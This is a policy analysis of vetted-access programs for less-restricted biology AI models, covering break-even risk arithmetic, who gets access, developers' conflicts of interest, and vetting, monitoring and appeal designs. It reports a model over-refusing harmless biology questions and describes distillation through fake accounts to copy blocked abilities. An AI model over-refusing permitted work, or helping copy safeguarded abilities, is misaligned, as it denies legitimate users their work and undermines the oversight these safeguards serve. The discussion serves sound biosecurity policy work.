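Epoch AI estimates that open models have historically trailed the best proprietary ones by three to seven months. If the same lag applies in biology, anyone could have downloaded a model as capable as those in the two novice studies by the spring of 2026, so blocking those abilities on Claude or ChatGPT today would prevent little. Restrictions mainly limit access to abilities that only the newest hosted models have.

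A lead of a few months still has some value because it recurs with each new generation of hosted models, so the most dangerous abilities always reach the general public a little late. Defenders can use the delay if they have access themselves. Hosting also let Anthropic see what the bird flu researcher was doing, and the researcher had to use weaker models for weeks.

Distillation could shorten the lead. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, often collected through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic warns that people can then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. The only misuse of Fable or Mythos in the September report was a case of distillation. Each access grant creates another account that someone could steal and use to copy answers that the public model would block. Limiting how many answers each account can collect would help prevent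 this, whatever the scientist is working on.

The value of restricting access therefore depends on the subject. Keeping vetted scientists out hinders research and prevents almost no harm when the subject is well-known biology that open models already explain. Restrictions prevent much more harm when only Mythos has a new ability, especially one that helps experts, so the case for careful review is stronger there.

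### The break-even probability

A simple formula shows how much extra risk the benefits of wider access could justify:

largest acceptable added probability of an attack per year = added benefit per year ÷ harm from one attack

Suppose, for illustration, that a program produced $1 billion of extra research value a year, and that an attack would do $10 trillion of harm. On these assumptions, the program would be worthwhile if it raised the yearly chance of such an attack by less than 1 in 10,000 ($1 billion divided by $10 trillion), because the expected harm would then be smaller than the benefit.

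The answer moves in proportion to both figures, as these other illustrative cases show:

| Added benefit per year | Harm from one attack | Largest acceptable added probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 billion | $100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $10 billion | $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |

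The harm figure depends a lot on whether it includes deaths. The International Monetary Fund's $13.8 trillion estimate for COVID-19 covers only lost output. If an attack killed ten million people and the government valued each life at $10 million, the deaths would add $100 trillion. With $10 trillion of economic damage, the total would be $110 trillion, and a program worth $1 billion a year could justify an added risk of only 1 in 110,000.

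The benefit could also be much larger than $1 billion if wider access helped to stop natural pandemics. Suppose such a pandemic has a 2% chance each year and would cost $10 trillion, for an expected loss of $200 billion a year. If access to better models reduced that loss by 1%, it would save $2 billion a year, twice the research benefit in the first example. Giving access to vaccine developers and public-health laboratories might therefore justify more risk than their share of ordinary research suggests.

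To use the formula, someone also has to estimate the risk that the program adds. A program might cover a thousand laboratories with ten scientists each, or 10,000 people. If one in a million of them attempted an attack in a given year, there would be an attempt about once a century. If the model raised an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, the program would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack each year, which is the break-even point in the first example. If the model raised the chance of success by ten percentage points, the added risk would be ten times the break-even point. Vetting that excluded nine out of ten would-be attackers would bring it back to break-even.

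No experiment has measured these numbers for trained scientists, so the formula can't establish whether a program is safe enough, but it does show which claims would have to be true. Giving a thousand laboratories access makes sense only if malicious users are extremely rare, the model adds little to what they can already do, or monitoring would stop most of them, while keeping all thousand out makes sense only if the benefits are small or the added danger is large.

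Open models reduce both the added risk and the benefit of wider access. If an attacker could get four-fifths of the same help from a downloaded model, the program would add only a fifth of the risk it otherwise would. Honest scientists could download the model too, so the program would also help them less. The fact that dangerous help is available anyway supports wider access only if access restrictions hold back scientists more than attackers. This is plausible for universities, which may forbid unapproved software and care about following the rules.

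The formula also works better for individual groups of users than for a whole program. A benefit of $1 billion a year spread evenly across a thousand laboratories is $1 million each, which would justify an added risk of 1 in 10 million per laboratory. A genomics group that studies inherited disease might produce that benefit with far less risk. A virology project on transmissibility might exceed the limit by itself, and the harmless work of the other 999 laboratories would not justify its risk.

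## Who gets access and whether it is too concentrated

Nobody outside the companies can say who uses the less-restricted biology models. In August, Anthropic reported that it had enrolled its first life-science participants, but it has not published their names or their number. OpenAI has named a handful of partners. Critics who call access too concentrated often run together three separate problems:

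- Large drug companies and rich universities may hold most of the access grants.
- Only a few developers supply the models.
- Those developers, and the agencies they consult, decide who gets in.

Having more developers might not widen access, since a dozen competing developers could all sell to the same twenty drug companies, while a single developer could admit ten thousand small laboratories. A remedy for one kind of concentration can therefore leave other kinds unchanged or make them worse.

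### What concentration could do to science

If mostly rich institutions get access, their early lead could grow. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Ambitious scientists may take up AI sooner, which could explain the difference, and most of the papers predate models like Mythos. But if AI caused even part of the difference, a laboratory without access would have a weaker record at its next grant application, and reviewers might mistake that for a lack of talent.

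The same study found that AI use narrowed the range of topics scientists worked on by nearly 5%. Having few suppliers could narrow it further, because virologists who plan their experiments with the same two or three models will tend to get the same suggestions and the same mistakes. A scientist who can ask models from two developers the same question is more likely to notice a wrong DNA sequence.

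A start-up is less able to compete if it can't get the tools that its larger rivals use. Restricted access also makes scientific results harder to check. When a result depends on Mythos, a critic without access can repeat the laboratory experiment but can't check whether the model would give the same advice again, or what it would have suggested to a more sceptical user.

Concentrating access decisions mostly damages trust, because outsiders can't tell a refusal made for good safety reasons from one made to protect a favoured customer. Tech Jack Solutions' *Before the Rules Exist* argues that criteria set by one vendor, without public input, provide no way to challenge or revise them. The source is a technology vendor's blog, and it notes that several details of OpenAI's program were unconfirmed, but the argument holds because OpenAI's published terms include no appeal process.

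### Who has access so far

OpenAI's named partners for GPT-Rosalind include a federal laboratory, an international vaccine coalition, a specialist biosecurity company and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which is part of the university that has led the country in research spending for decades. Four organizations are too few to show a pattern, and biodefense work naturally attracts large public bodies.

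Anthropic names many more life-science partners for its ordinary models. *Claude for Life Science Teams* features the drug company AbbVie and Evinova, which works on clinical trials. Anthropic chose as its founding partners in the life sciences the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which has an endowment of more than $20 billion. These partnerships show which institutions Anthropic has chosen to work with, but they don't prove that the same institutions get Mythos, because companies like to advertise famous customers.

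The partners also include small companies. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* describes projects at BigHat Biosciences, Divergence Labs and Enveda as well as at Bristol Myers Squibb. BigHat used Claude with automated equipment to test about 1,010 variants of two antibody fragments in ten weeks. A small company with good equipment can evidently become a partner, though one without it may find this harder.

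Small firms can apply to both companies' programs, but Tech Jack Solutions points out that the main contractor on a federal contract might have access while a small subcontractor does not, and that federal purchasing rules don't address this. The main contractor could then run the subcontractor's data through the model and learn more from it than the subcontractor could.

Independent scientists are worst off. OpenAI's Trusted Access excludes them, and Anthropic has not made clear whether they can apply. A virologist who retires or is between jobs has no employer to vouch for her, even though she is as knowledgeable as before.

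No rule excludes less wealthy universities, but applying takes them more time per laboratory. Suppose the legal review, the security controls and the choice of a responsible person take 200 hours. That is four hours per laboratory at a university where 50 laboratories want access, and 200 hours at a college where only one does. The college might reasonably decide not to apply, and it would then not appear in any count of refusals.

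Researchers abroad depend on both the companies and the US government for access. The June export-control order applied to foreign nationals, and Anthropic does not offer its free credits to residents of China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. US sanctions give the company little choice about excluding some of these countries.

Some biosecurity experts worry about such exclusions. A paper in *Science*, endorsed by more than 100 researchers, called for limits on a narrow band of dangerous pathogen data, Newsmax reported in February. The paper also asked governments to ensure that biosecurity concerns "do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations". Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, a co-author, wanted legitimate researchers to have the data but opposed anonymous downloads. The proposal concerns data, but an access program for models could follow the same principle.

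### The missing figures

A count of approved organizations would be a start, but it could mislead. Imagine a program with ten drug companies of 500 scientists each and 90 laboratories of ten scientists each. The laboratories would hold 90% of the grants, while the drug companies would have 5,000 of the 5,900 users, or 85%. Developers should publish both numbers, along with several others:

| Figure | What it would reveal |
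|---|---|
| Applications, approvals and refusals, by type and size of organization | Whether small applicants fail more often or rarely apply |
| Approved users and amount of use, by type of organization | Whether a few large customers dominate |
| Share of all use by the ten largest users | The same, in one number that is easy to compare over time |
| Median wait for a decision | Whether well-known institutions get faster answers |
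| Approvals by country | How far access extends beyond the United States |
| Approvals and refusals of the developer's partners and competitors | Whether business interests affect decisions |

All of these figures could be split between Standard and High-risk Use, or the equivalent at other companies, because a program might admit small laboratories for routine work but not for anything sensitive.

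Developers can fairly object that an attacker might learn where to look from details about a few High-risk projects. They could leave out names and merge any category that has fewer than five projects into another. The objection hardly applies to the number of universities with Standard Use, because an attacker could do little with that number.

If Anthropic refused 40% of small companies and 10% of large ones, the gap could reflect bias or weaker biosafety arrangements at the small companies. A breakdown of the reasons for refusal would help distinguish the two, and weak applicants could use it to see what to fix.

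### When the gatekeeper does biology itself

Anthropic decides which biologists may use Mythos, and it is also becoming a biology company. It has opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, and one of Business Standard's sources said the company wants Claude to direct robots through experiments there with little human help. It has also bought Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock. Anthropic confirmed the purchase but not the price, and said the deal would help build tools for drug development.

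Anthropic also acquired a drug developer, Mithril Medicine, in July and announced the purchase on October 27, according to Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026). Mithril was a one-person company whose founder used Claude to coordinate work at 11 outside laboratories. Its treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy became Anthropic's first in-house drug programs.

In September, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters that the company was "not competing with pharma and biotech companies" whose business is bringing drugs to market. He said Anthropic does not run clinical trials for now and works on needs that the industry would not address. Mithril's programs are consistent with both statements, because they target rare diseases and have only reached testing in mice. But customers who read the interview would not have known that Anthropic already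 owned a drug program.

The limits protect large drug companies better than small ones. Many small biotechs never run a late-stage trial. They find a promising molecule, patent it, and license it to a bigger company. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, infers that Anthropic may license its discoveries too, based on a statement by Kauderer-Abrams. If this guess is right, Anthropic would be selling the same thing as the small biotechs that apply to it for access.

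A developer in this position can favour itself in several ways. It could refuse a competitor, or delay the decision until its own scientists had filed a patent. It could learn a rival's plans from an application, since applicants have to describe their projects. Its staff might also see a rival's questions, because Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default. Business Standard's sources said customers may worry about Anthropic learning from their drug programs, even though the company walls off their data.

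Applicants for Anthropic's free credits must accept that Anthropic may have developed or commissioned material similar or identical to what they submit, and they must waive any claims over the similarity. Companies that run competitions often include such a clause to prevent nuisance lawsuits. The clause mattered less when Anthropic only sold software, but a scientist who now submits an idea for treating muscular dystrophy is sending it to a company with its own muscular dystrophy program.

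Anthropic's commercial ties create a milder conflict. Business Standard lists Novo Nordisk, Roche's Genentech and Bristol Myers Squibb among the drug companies that receive Anthropic's services and tools, and Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, sits on Anthropic's board. A rival of Novartis that applies for Mythos may wonder whether he will see its application. Nothing in the public record suggests that Narasimhan helps decide who gets access, or that Anthropic has ever refused a competitor unfairly.

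Google DeepMind has a similar problem. It runs an access program, and its parent company, Alphabet, also owns the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs.

Anthropic's own biology work also has benefits, because its scientists learn where Claude fails in real work and have reported some of those failures. Mithril's team reviewed six of Claude's errors. At least three had reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. One email asked for too little material per tube, and someone corrected it before filling began.

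The team also acknowledged weaknesses in its main result, which was that seven treated mice had nearly twice the grip strength of four untreated ones. The researchers assigned treatment by litter instead of at random. They also tested the two groups at least 126 days apart, and the whole colony was moved in between. This openness is valuable, but independent scientists still need to be able to repeat the work, including any part that depends on a restricted model.

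Anthropic could resolve much of the conflict of interest without giving up its work in biology. It could bar the people who review applications from working on its drug programs and from sharing what they read. Someone outside the company could check the reasons for rejecting a competitor's application. Amazon faced a related complaint in Europe because it sold its own goods on the marketplace it ran. In 2022, it promised the European Commission to stop using other sellers' private data to compete with them. Anthropic could include the same promise about applications and prompts in its contracts.

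### Free seats and credits

Developers sometimes answer complaints about concentration by pointing to what they give away. Anthropic's offers differ in who qualifies and how much they are worth:

| Offer | Who can get it | Value at regular prices |
|---|---|---|
| Team plan for scientists | Research groups at universities and nonprofits | $240 a year for a standard seat, $1,020 for a premium seat |
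| AI for Science credits | Researchers whose projects pass a biosecurity check | Up to $50,000 per project |
| Rare-disease grants | Basic researchers and early-stage biotechs | Up to $50,000 over six months |
| Claude Science projects | Up to 50 projects | Up to $30,000 per project |

The seats go to laboratories that few companies would seek as customers. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) allows each group up to 25 seats, so the first 10,000 seats will go to at least 400 groups. Anthropic says it reviews most applications within five to seven business days. A university with no AI budget may be able to use Claude only if the seats are free.

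The scale is still small. The world had nearly 9 million full-time researchers in 2018, according to UNESCO, so 10,000 seats would cover about one in 900. If all 10,000 were premium seats, Anthropic would forgo about $10 million a year.

For-profit companies can't get the free seats, and a biotech with three employees pays the same price per seat as a large drug company. The rare-disease grants were an exception because Anthropic reserved one of the two tracks for early-stage biotechs. The projects with Claude Science, Anthropic's research workbench, initially emphasized biology, but they run for only three months, according to Turner.

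None of these offers lifts the biology blocks. Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026) reports that winners could spend their credits on Opus or other generally available models approved for biology. The vaccine laboratory can't spend a $50,000 award on Mythos, though that amount would cover its Mythos bill for almost three and a half years.

The offers therefore spread ordinary AI more widely but barely change who holds access grants. They may even widen the gap in the blocked subjects. A free tool that is useful to a poor laboratory studying plant genetics is much less useful to one studying viruses.

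Free and discounted seats can also make research groups more dependent on a few suppliers. The promotional price for Claude lasts 12 months. After that, the yearly bill for a ten-person group with premium seats would rise from $1,800 to $12,000 at the current regular price. By then the group would have built its methods around Claude and would have to rewrite its workflows to switch, so many groups will probably pay the higher price. OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT to academics is likely to have a similar effect.

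Anthropic could make its credits more useful by letting laboratories that pass the vetting for Mythos spend their existing credits on it. Anthropic wants to keep the free program cheap to run, but this exception would add little work because the laboratories would already have passed the vetting.

### What federal funding suggests about federal access

Supporters of a federal program hope that a public agency would share access more fairly than a company would. The NIH's record is the obvious test of this, because the agency has decided for decades which institutions get scarce resources for biology.

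The NIH's record in distributing research money is not encouraging. In *High cost of bias*, Wayne Wahls (2018) compared NIH project funding at a cross-section of institutions between 2006 and 2015. Applications from prestigious institutions were 65% more likely to succeed, and their awards were 50% larger. Yet the less prestigious institutions produced 65% more publications per dollar. Publications are a crude measure, and prestigious institutions may take on more expensive work, such as large clinical studies, but the figures provide no evidence that the extra money went where it achieved the most.

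An access program that followed the same pattern would favour the same institutions. If equal numbers of prestigious and less prestigious laboratories applied for 1,000 places, and the prestigious ones were 65% more likely to succeed, they would get about 623 of the places. If their awards were also 50% larger, they would get 71% of the money.

Adding more places might not make access less concentrated. In *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding*, Lauer and Roychowdhury (2021) found that funding inequality between institutions began to worsen while Congress was doubling the NIH's budget, from 1998 to 2003, and had eased only modestly by 2020. Institutions with many skilled grant writers are well placed to win new money and would be just as well placed to win new access.

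The NIH has one program that works directly against this concentration, the Institutional Development Awards. They go only to institutions in 23 states and Puerto Rico, which have historically received little NIH funding. The awards account for about 1% of the agency's budget, so they can't change the overall distribution much. But an AI access program could easily adopt a similar rule and reserve a tenth or a fifth of its places for institutions that win few federal grants.

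Federal involvement could also leave supply concentrated in a few companies. According to CoinGape, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for $2 billion of the $2.4 billion that 11 technology firms promised to the Genesis Mission. An agency that already relies on these companies for its scientists' tools would probably turn to them again.

Openness is the best reason to involve the NIH. The agency publishes its awards in a searchable database, with the institution and the amount. Wahls could measure the bias because the data were public, and Lauer, who ran the NIH's outside grants, helped measure it from inside the agency. Nobody can do the same for Anthropic or OpenAI. A federal program might well be unfair at first, but outsiders could show this and Congress could intervene.

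### Whether a small group is safer

Some people would accept all this unfairness for the sake of safety. If everyone with access had the same small chance of misusing the model, cutting the number of users from 10,000 to 1,000 would cut the risk by nine-tenths. With fewer users, a developer can also get to know them and has fewer accounts to protect from thieves.

This is a good argument for limiting how many people have access, but concentrating access in large institutions doesn't do that. A drug company that gives 5,000 scientists access adds as many potential attackers as 500 laboratories of ten. The company may supervise them better because it has a security department, but in a laboratory of ten, everyone knows what everyone else is working on.

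An employer's prestige is also a poor guide to who is safe. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The Justice Department concluded that they were sent by Bruce Ivins, who worked at the Army's main biodefense laboratory. He died before any trial, and an expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, the attacker would have passed almost any check based on his employer.

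The argument for limiting access to a small group is strongest for High-risk Use, where one bad decision could do the most damage and reviewers need time for each project. It is much weaker for routine work, where the model adds little to what an attacker could get from an open model. A sensible program could keep the High-risk Use group small while letting more people use the model for routine work.

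A wider group could still be a vetted one. With 1,000 places for Standard Use, one possible division would be:

- 500 places for the best projects from any university, public laboratory or nonprofit
- 250 for qualified applicants from institutions that win little federal money, drawn by lottery if too many apply
- 150 for small companies
- 50 for independent scientists with a sponsor
- 50 for short grants to people who want to check published results

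Large drug companies would apply separately and pay for their own vetting, so they would not take places from anyone else. Setting some places aside matters more than the exact numbers, because the NIH's experience suggests that under open competition alone, most places would go to the same institutions.

All applicants would face the same questions about identity, project and biosafety, but those without a large employer would need another way to answer them. Small companies that run gene-therapy trials already hire outside biosafety committees to review their work, and an access program could accept these committees' reports. An independent virologist could find a university willing to sponsor her, check her project, and take responsibility for reporting problems. Some applicants would fail to find a sponsor, but they would still know what access required.

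## What oversight expanded use would need

Giving access to small companies and independent scientists would require vetting people unknown to reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and supervising them afterwards. The vaccine laboratory's growth project is a useful example to follow from application to closure, because it needs some of the most sensitive advice and the people running it are honest. Three older US systems each do part of this work: the registration of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, the NIH's controls on human genetic data, and universities' reviews of dual-use research. All three have had delays or failures that an AI program could learn from.

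One workable division of responsibility would be:

| Step | Who should be responsible | What is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Check the person | A federal office or a body it accredits | A clean record reveals little about intent |
| Check the institution and project | The university's biosafety committee, then an outside reviewer | Colleagues approve each other's work |
| Limit what the model will answer | The developer, using shared public categories | An update changes the model's refusals |
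| Secure the account | The laboratory and the developer | Someone shares or steals a login |
| Keep and review logs | The developer's software, then people who know the project | An insider's questions look like normal work |
| Report incidents | The laboratory and the developer, to one federal office | Embarrassed staff wait too long |
| Suspend and hear appeals | The developer suspends; an independent panel hears the appeal | The appeal outlasts the grant |
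| Renew or close | The developer, after a fresh project review | Renewal becomes a formality |

### Matching the checks to the danger

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a detailed guide to how strict the checks should be. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort tools into four risk levels. The level determines who may use a tool, and so does the way people reach it:

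| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

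A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact belongs at level 1, while one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on how variants behave belongs at level 4. Above level 1, hosting a model lowers the required check by one step.

The framework covers tools trained on biological data, such as Evo 2, so applying it to Mythos takes some interpretation. If Mythos without its biology safeguards counts as level 4, a user of the hosted version would need only a general reason for access. High-risk Use reportedly requires a specific project, as the framework does for handing over the whole model. The stricter rule makes sense here. Hosted tools get easier terms because the host supervises them, and removing the filters takes away part of that supervision.

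The lightest check requires a reviewer to confirm an email address and an affiliation. The middle check adds a video call or government identification, and some sign of scientific work, such as publications. The strictest also requires the reviewer to look at funding documents and speak to someone else at the institution who knows the project. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often ask for a biosafety officer's signature as well when an order is risky. The vaccine laboratory could probably collect all of this in a week.

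A new company in Kenya might struggle to provide the evidence needed for access, even if its work were as good as an established institution's. People Carter and Butchello interviewed worried that such evidence favours rich, established institutions, and one wanted a person instead of software to decide who gets access. The framework is based on interviews and a workshop, so nobody has yet measured how many attackers its checks would stop.

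### Checking the person

The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, has the most experience checking individuals. A laboratory must register, name a responsible official and pass an inspection before it can hold a listed pathogen. Everyone who will have access sends fingerprints and a form to the FBI, which searches its databases for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction or links to terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous pathogens, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep watching for warning signs.

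The FBI had not finished the first round of checks by the November 2003 deadline, so the agencies had to issue provisional registrations to keep laboratories open. Dias and colleagues (2010) estimated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the cost per published paper on select agents rose two- to fivefold after the new laws. The field was also receiving large amounts of federal biodefense money at the time, which may explain part of the increase.

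Registration didn't prevent serious mistakes either. Over 12 years, a Defense Department laboratory sent almost 200 other laboratories live anthrax that it believed it had killed, and nobody noticed until 2015.

A database search also can't find what nobody has recorded. Bruce Ivins was the Army scientist blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. In 2011, an expert panel that reviewed his psychiatric records concluded that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from his security clearance if the Army had known about it.

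The select-agent rules don't fully carry over to AI because an inspector can count the vials in a freezer but can't track advice that someone remembers. The law also bars most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Copying it would exclude some Iranian scientists at American universities, regardless of their conduct. The FBI check seems worth having for High-risk Use, but it would be excessive for a genomics team that wants help with sequencing data.

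### Checking the institution and the project

Universities already review dual-use research. A federal policy that took effect in 2015 required scientists to tell their university if a project used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might have any of seven worrying effects, such as making a disease resistant to treatment. A university committee then decided whether the work was "dual-use research of concern". If it was, the university had 30 days to notify the funding agency and 90 days to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

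In 2022, scientists at Boston University combined parts of two coronavirus strains, and the experiment exposed two weaknesses in the system. The virus that causes COVID-19 was not on the list of 15, and because the system starts with the scientist's own report, it depends on the scientist's judgment. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the experiment. But officials at the NIH institute that funded related work by the team said they had not known about it in advance, and the university replied that it had no duty to tell them.

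The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

The university's biosafety committee should review the growth project first, because its members know the laboratory and can inspect it. But they work for an institution that wants the project to succeed, so an outside reviewer should confirm the decision for High-risk Use. If the university rejects the project, neither the developer nor the government should approve it.

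A committee reviews an experiment from a defined plan, but a scientist using Mythos may ask thousands of questions and change direction at any time. Reviewers can partly solve this by specifying the approved virus, methods and people in the grant. The developer's software could then flag questions about a different virus, and the laboratory could request an amendment if its plans had changed.

### What the checks cost honest applicants

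Nearly all applicants will be honest. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Suppose that 10,000 scientists apply for access and one of them is malicious. The reviewers catch 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 2% of honest ones. These are invented numbers, but they show how the errors add up:

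- expected malicious admissions: 1 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.1
- honest scientists refused: 9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The program would admit the attacker in about one in ten such rounds. It would refuse about 201 people, each with a less than half a percent chance of being the attacker. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against a person, and other developers shouldn't count it against them.

Stricter reviewers might catch 95% of malicious applicants but refuse 10% of honest ones. The expected number of malicious applicants admitted would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the number of honest applicants refused would rise from 200 to 1,000. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for a small number of very dangerous projects but would be hard to justify for routine work.

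Appeals carry some risk too. If a second panel reversed 90% of the wrongful refusals, only 20 honest scientists would remain shut out. But if the panel also let in a tenth of the attackers whom the first reviewers had caught, the expected number of attackers admitted would nearly double, from 0.1 to 0.19. For High-risk Use, the panel could reduce this risk by asking for new evidence, such as findings from a site visit, instead of rereading the same paperwork more leniently.

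Each renewal adds another chance that a project will lose access by mistake. If each of the growth project's six High-risk decisions carried an independent 2% chance of a wrongful refusal, the project would have an 11% chance of losing access by mistake over three years.

### Deciding what the grant opens

Since some attackers may get through, a grant should open no more than the work requires. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how security teams apply for the tier that best suits their work. For biology, *BioTIER* offers a usable starting point. Fifteen subject experts wrote its 542 questions, which fall into three sets:

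- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 questions on a narrow range of topics, such as getting hold of live high-risk pathogens or evading DNA screening. Models should refuse everyone except a few researchers who test the safeguards.
- Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) has 149 questions on subjects such as general virus-engineering methods. Verified scientists under institutional oversight should get answers.
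- Related Biology has 144 questions on ordinary science and on risky subjects at a general level. Everyone should get answers.

Most of the vaccine laboratory's questions about growing its virus would probably fall into the second set. A separate tag marks questions about select agents, so a developer could keep those questions blocked for a laboratory that isn't registered to hold the agents. If High-risk Use also lifts the blocks on the first set, Anthropic's grant gives more access than *BioTIER* recommends for anyone outside safety testing.

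The researchers tested 52 public models on the questions. Refusal rates on the two restricted sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was also too strict with the questions that everyone should be able to ask, answering only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes were concentrated near the boundary, on harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

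Refusal rates also changed within weeks. The researchers tested four models again in July 2026, and GPT-5.5's refusals in the restricted sets had dropped from 67.2% to 52.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. A reviewer might approve a project assuming that certain advice will stay blocked, and that assumption could be wrong a month later. Developers should repeat the test after every update and tell reviewers if the result changes.

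An auditor testing a less-restricted model would look for a different pattern, with refusals in the first set and answers in the second. This test would still be limited, because *BioTIER* records whether a model gave a substantive answer, regardless of quality, and the researchers did not try jailbreaks or long conversations. Even the four strictest models answered most questions on one dangerous theme, which the researchers did not name for safety reasons.

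The grant should cover tools as well as questions. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but Chan and colleagues report that other researchers trained it further on 110 such viruses. The model then gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Anthropic can't stop the vaccine laboratory from modifying Evo 2 on its own computers, but the grant could forbid the laboratory from using Mythos to help unless the project needs it.

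### Stolen accounts and trusted insiders

An attacker who can't pass the checks might steal the login of someone who has passed them. Each scientist should have a personal account protected by a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. When someone leaves, the laboratory should tell the developer the same day. If a team of ten shares one login, most of these protections fail, because the developer can no longer tell from the logs who asked what.

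A thief who gets into a scientist's account anyway may be detected if he uses it differently from its owner. People interviewed by Carter and Butchello thought that even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of requests could reveal unusual use. The developer could then pause the account and call the scientist on a phone number it already had. Monitoring would miss a thief who asked only a few questions a day about the virus the owner studies.

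A trusted insider is harder to catch because he has passed the checks honestly. If someone on the growth team wanted to misuse the virus, his questions to Mythos might look exactly like his colleagues'. Warning signs are more likely to appear in the laboratory, as missing samples, unexplained orders or work at odd hours. The university's biosafety officer should therefore receive a summary of anything the developer flags and compare it with the laboratory's records.

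For the most sensitive topics, the developer could also require a second approved scientist to authorize the session. This would take a few minutes and make it harder for one person to act alone. It would not stop two people working together, and in a small laboratory the second scientist might approve every request out of habit. Occasional checks by someone outside the team would help reduce that risk.

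Automated monitoring also requires people to review the requests it flags. If 10,000 users each sent 20 requests a day and the software flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have 200 cases a day. At 15 minutes each, those cases would take 50 hours, or about six full-time reviewers. If the software flagged one request in a hundred, the program would need more than 60. Reviewers with that many harmless cases would soon start clearing them without reading them carefully, so a more sensitive filter could make the system less likely to catch an attacker.

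### Monitoring confidential research

Laboratories have commercial reasons to keep their questions from a developer, and scientists may also worry about government access. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists might not want to identify themselves because they feared funding cuts or intimidation over their research interests.

Identity checks also create sensitive records. Companies that collect facial data without proper consent face penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation in Illinois, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. A program could often avoid this problem by accepting a university's own identity check and keeping no face scans.

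The conflict is easier to manage if the program separates the record of use from the content. The developer could log the account, time, tool and broad subject of each session. The full text would stay encrypted, and a reviewer could open it only after a session was flagged. Opening it would require keys from both the reviewer and an independent custodian, so neither could browse the research alone.

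For Standard Use, the laboratory could store the text of its exchanges with the model, as some of Anthropic's customers will under its new system. An insider who had misused the model might edit that text, so the developer could keep a hash of each exchange, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one word produces a different hash, so an auditor could detect the edit without the developer ever storing the text. But a hash can't restore a deleted file, so an outside custodian should hold the full logs for High-risk Use.

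Anthropic's default retention period of 30 days is also too short for an investigation that begins with a suspicious DNA order three months after the model was used. Select-agent laboratories must keep their records for three years, which seems a reasonable period for High-risk logs. Longer storage gives thieves more to steal, so logs of routine work should be deleted sooner.

Some participants in the NTI project raised the possibility of linking monitoring to law enforcement. Outside emergencies, investigators should need a warrant to read the monitored text. Without that requirement, honest scientists may take their questions to an open model that nobody monitors.

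### Incidents, suspension and appeal

A select-agent laboratory must report a theft, loss or release immediately and file a written report within seven days. Users of the NIH's genetic data must report a security breach within 24 hours, and OpenAI sets the same deadline for its biology customers. But a report sent only to OpenAI doesn't warn Anthropic. One federal office should receive reports from every laboratory and developer and alert the others when an account thief or someone using a false identity might turn up elsewhere.

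People delay reports when they expect punishment. Aviation regulators reduced this problem by letting NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, collect confidential reports of mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. A program that expands AI access could likewise be lenient with scientists who admit sharing a password and punish those who hide it. As in aviation, this leniency would not cover crimes or deliberate misuse.

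The developer should be able to suspend an account immediately, but the program needs deadlines for explaining and reviewing the suspension. It could give the laboratory a written reason within two working days and a decision from an independent panel within two weeks. The panel should include a biologist who works for neither the developer nor the laboratory. If the full reason would reveal how the monitoring works, the laboratory could get a summary while the panel sees the full version.

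Two weeks is already 8% of a six-month grant. The laboratory should keep its access to the public model in the meantime, be able to retrieve its earlier work, and get the lost time back if it wins. If the panel misses its deadline, the suspension should continue for High-risk Use but lapse for Standard Use, unless the developer shows a specific danger.

### Renewal and closure

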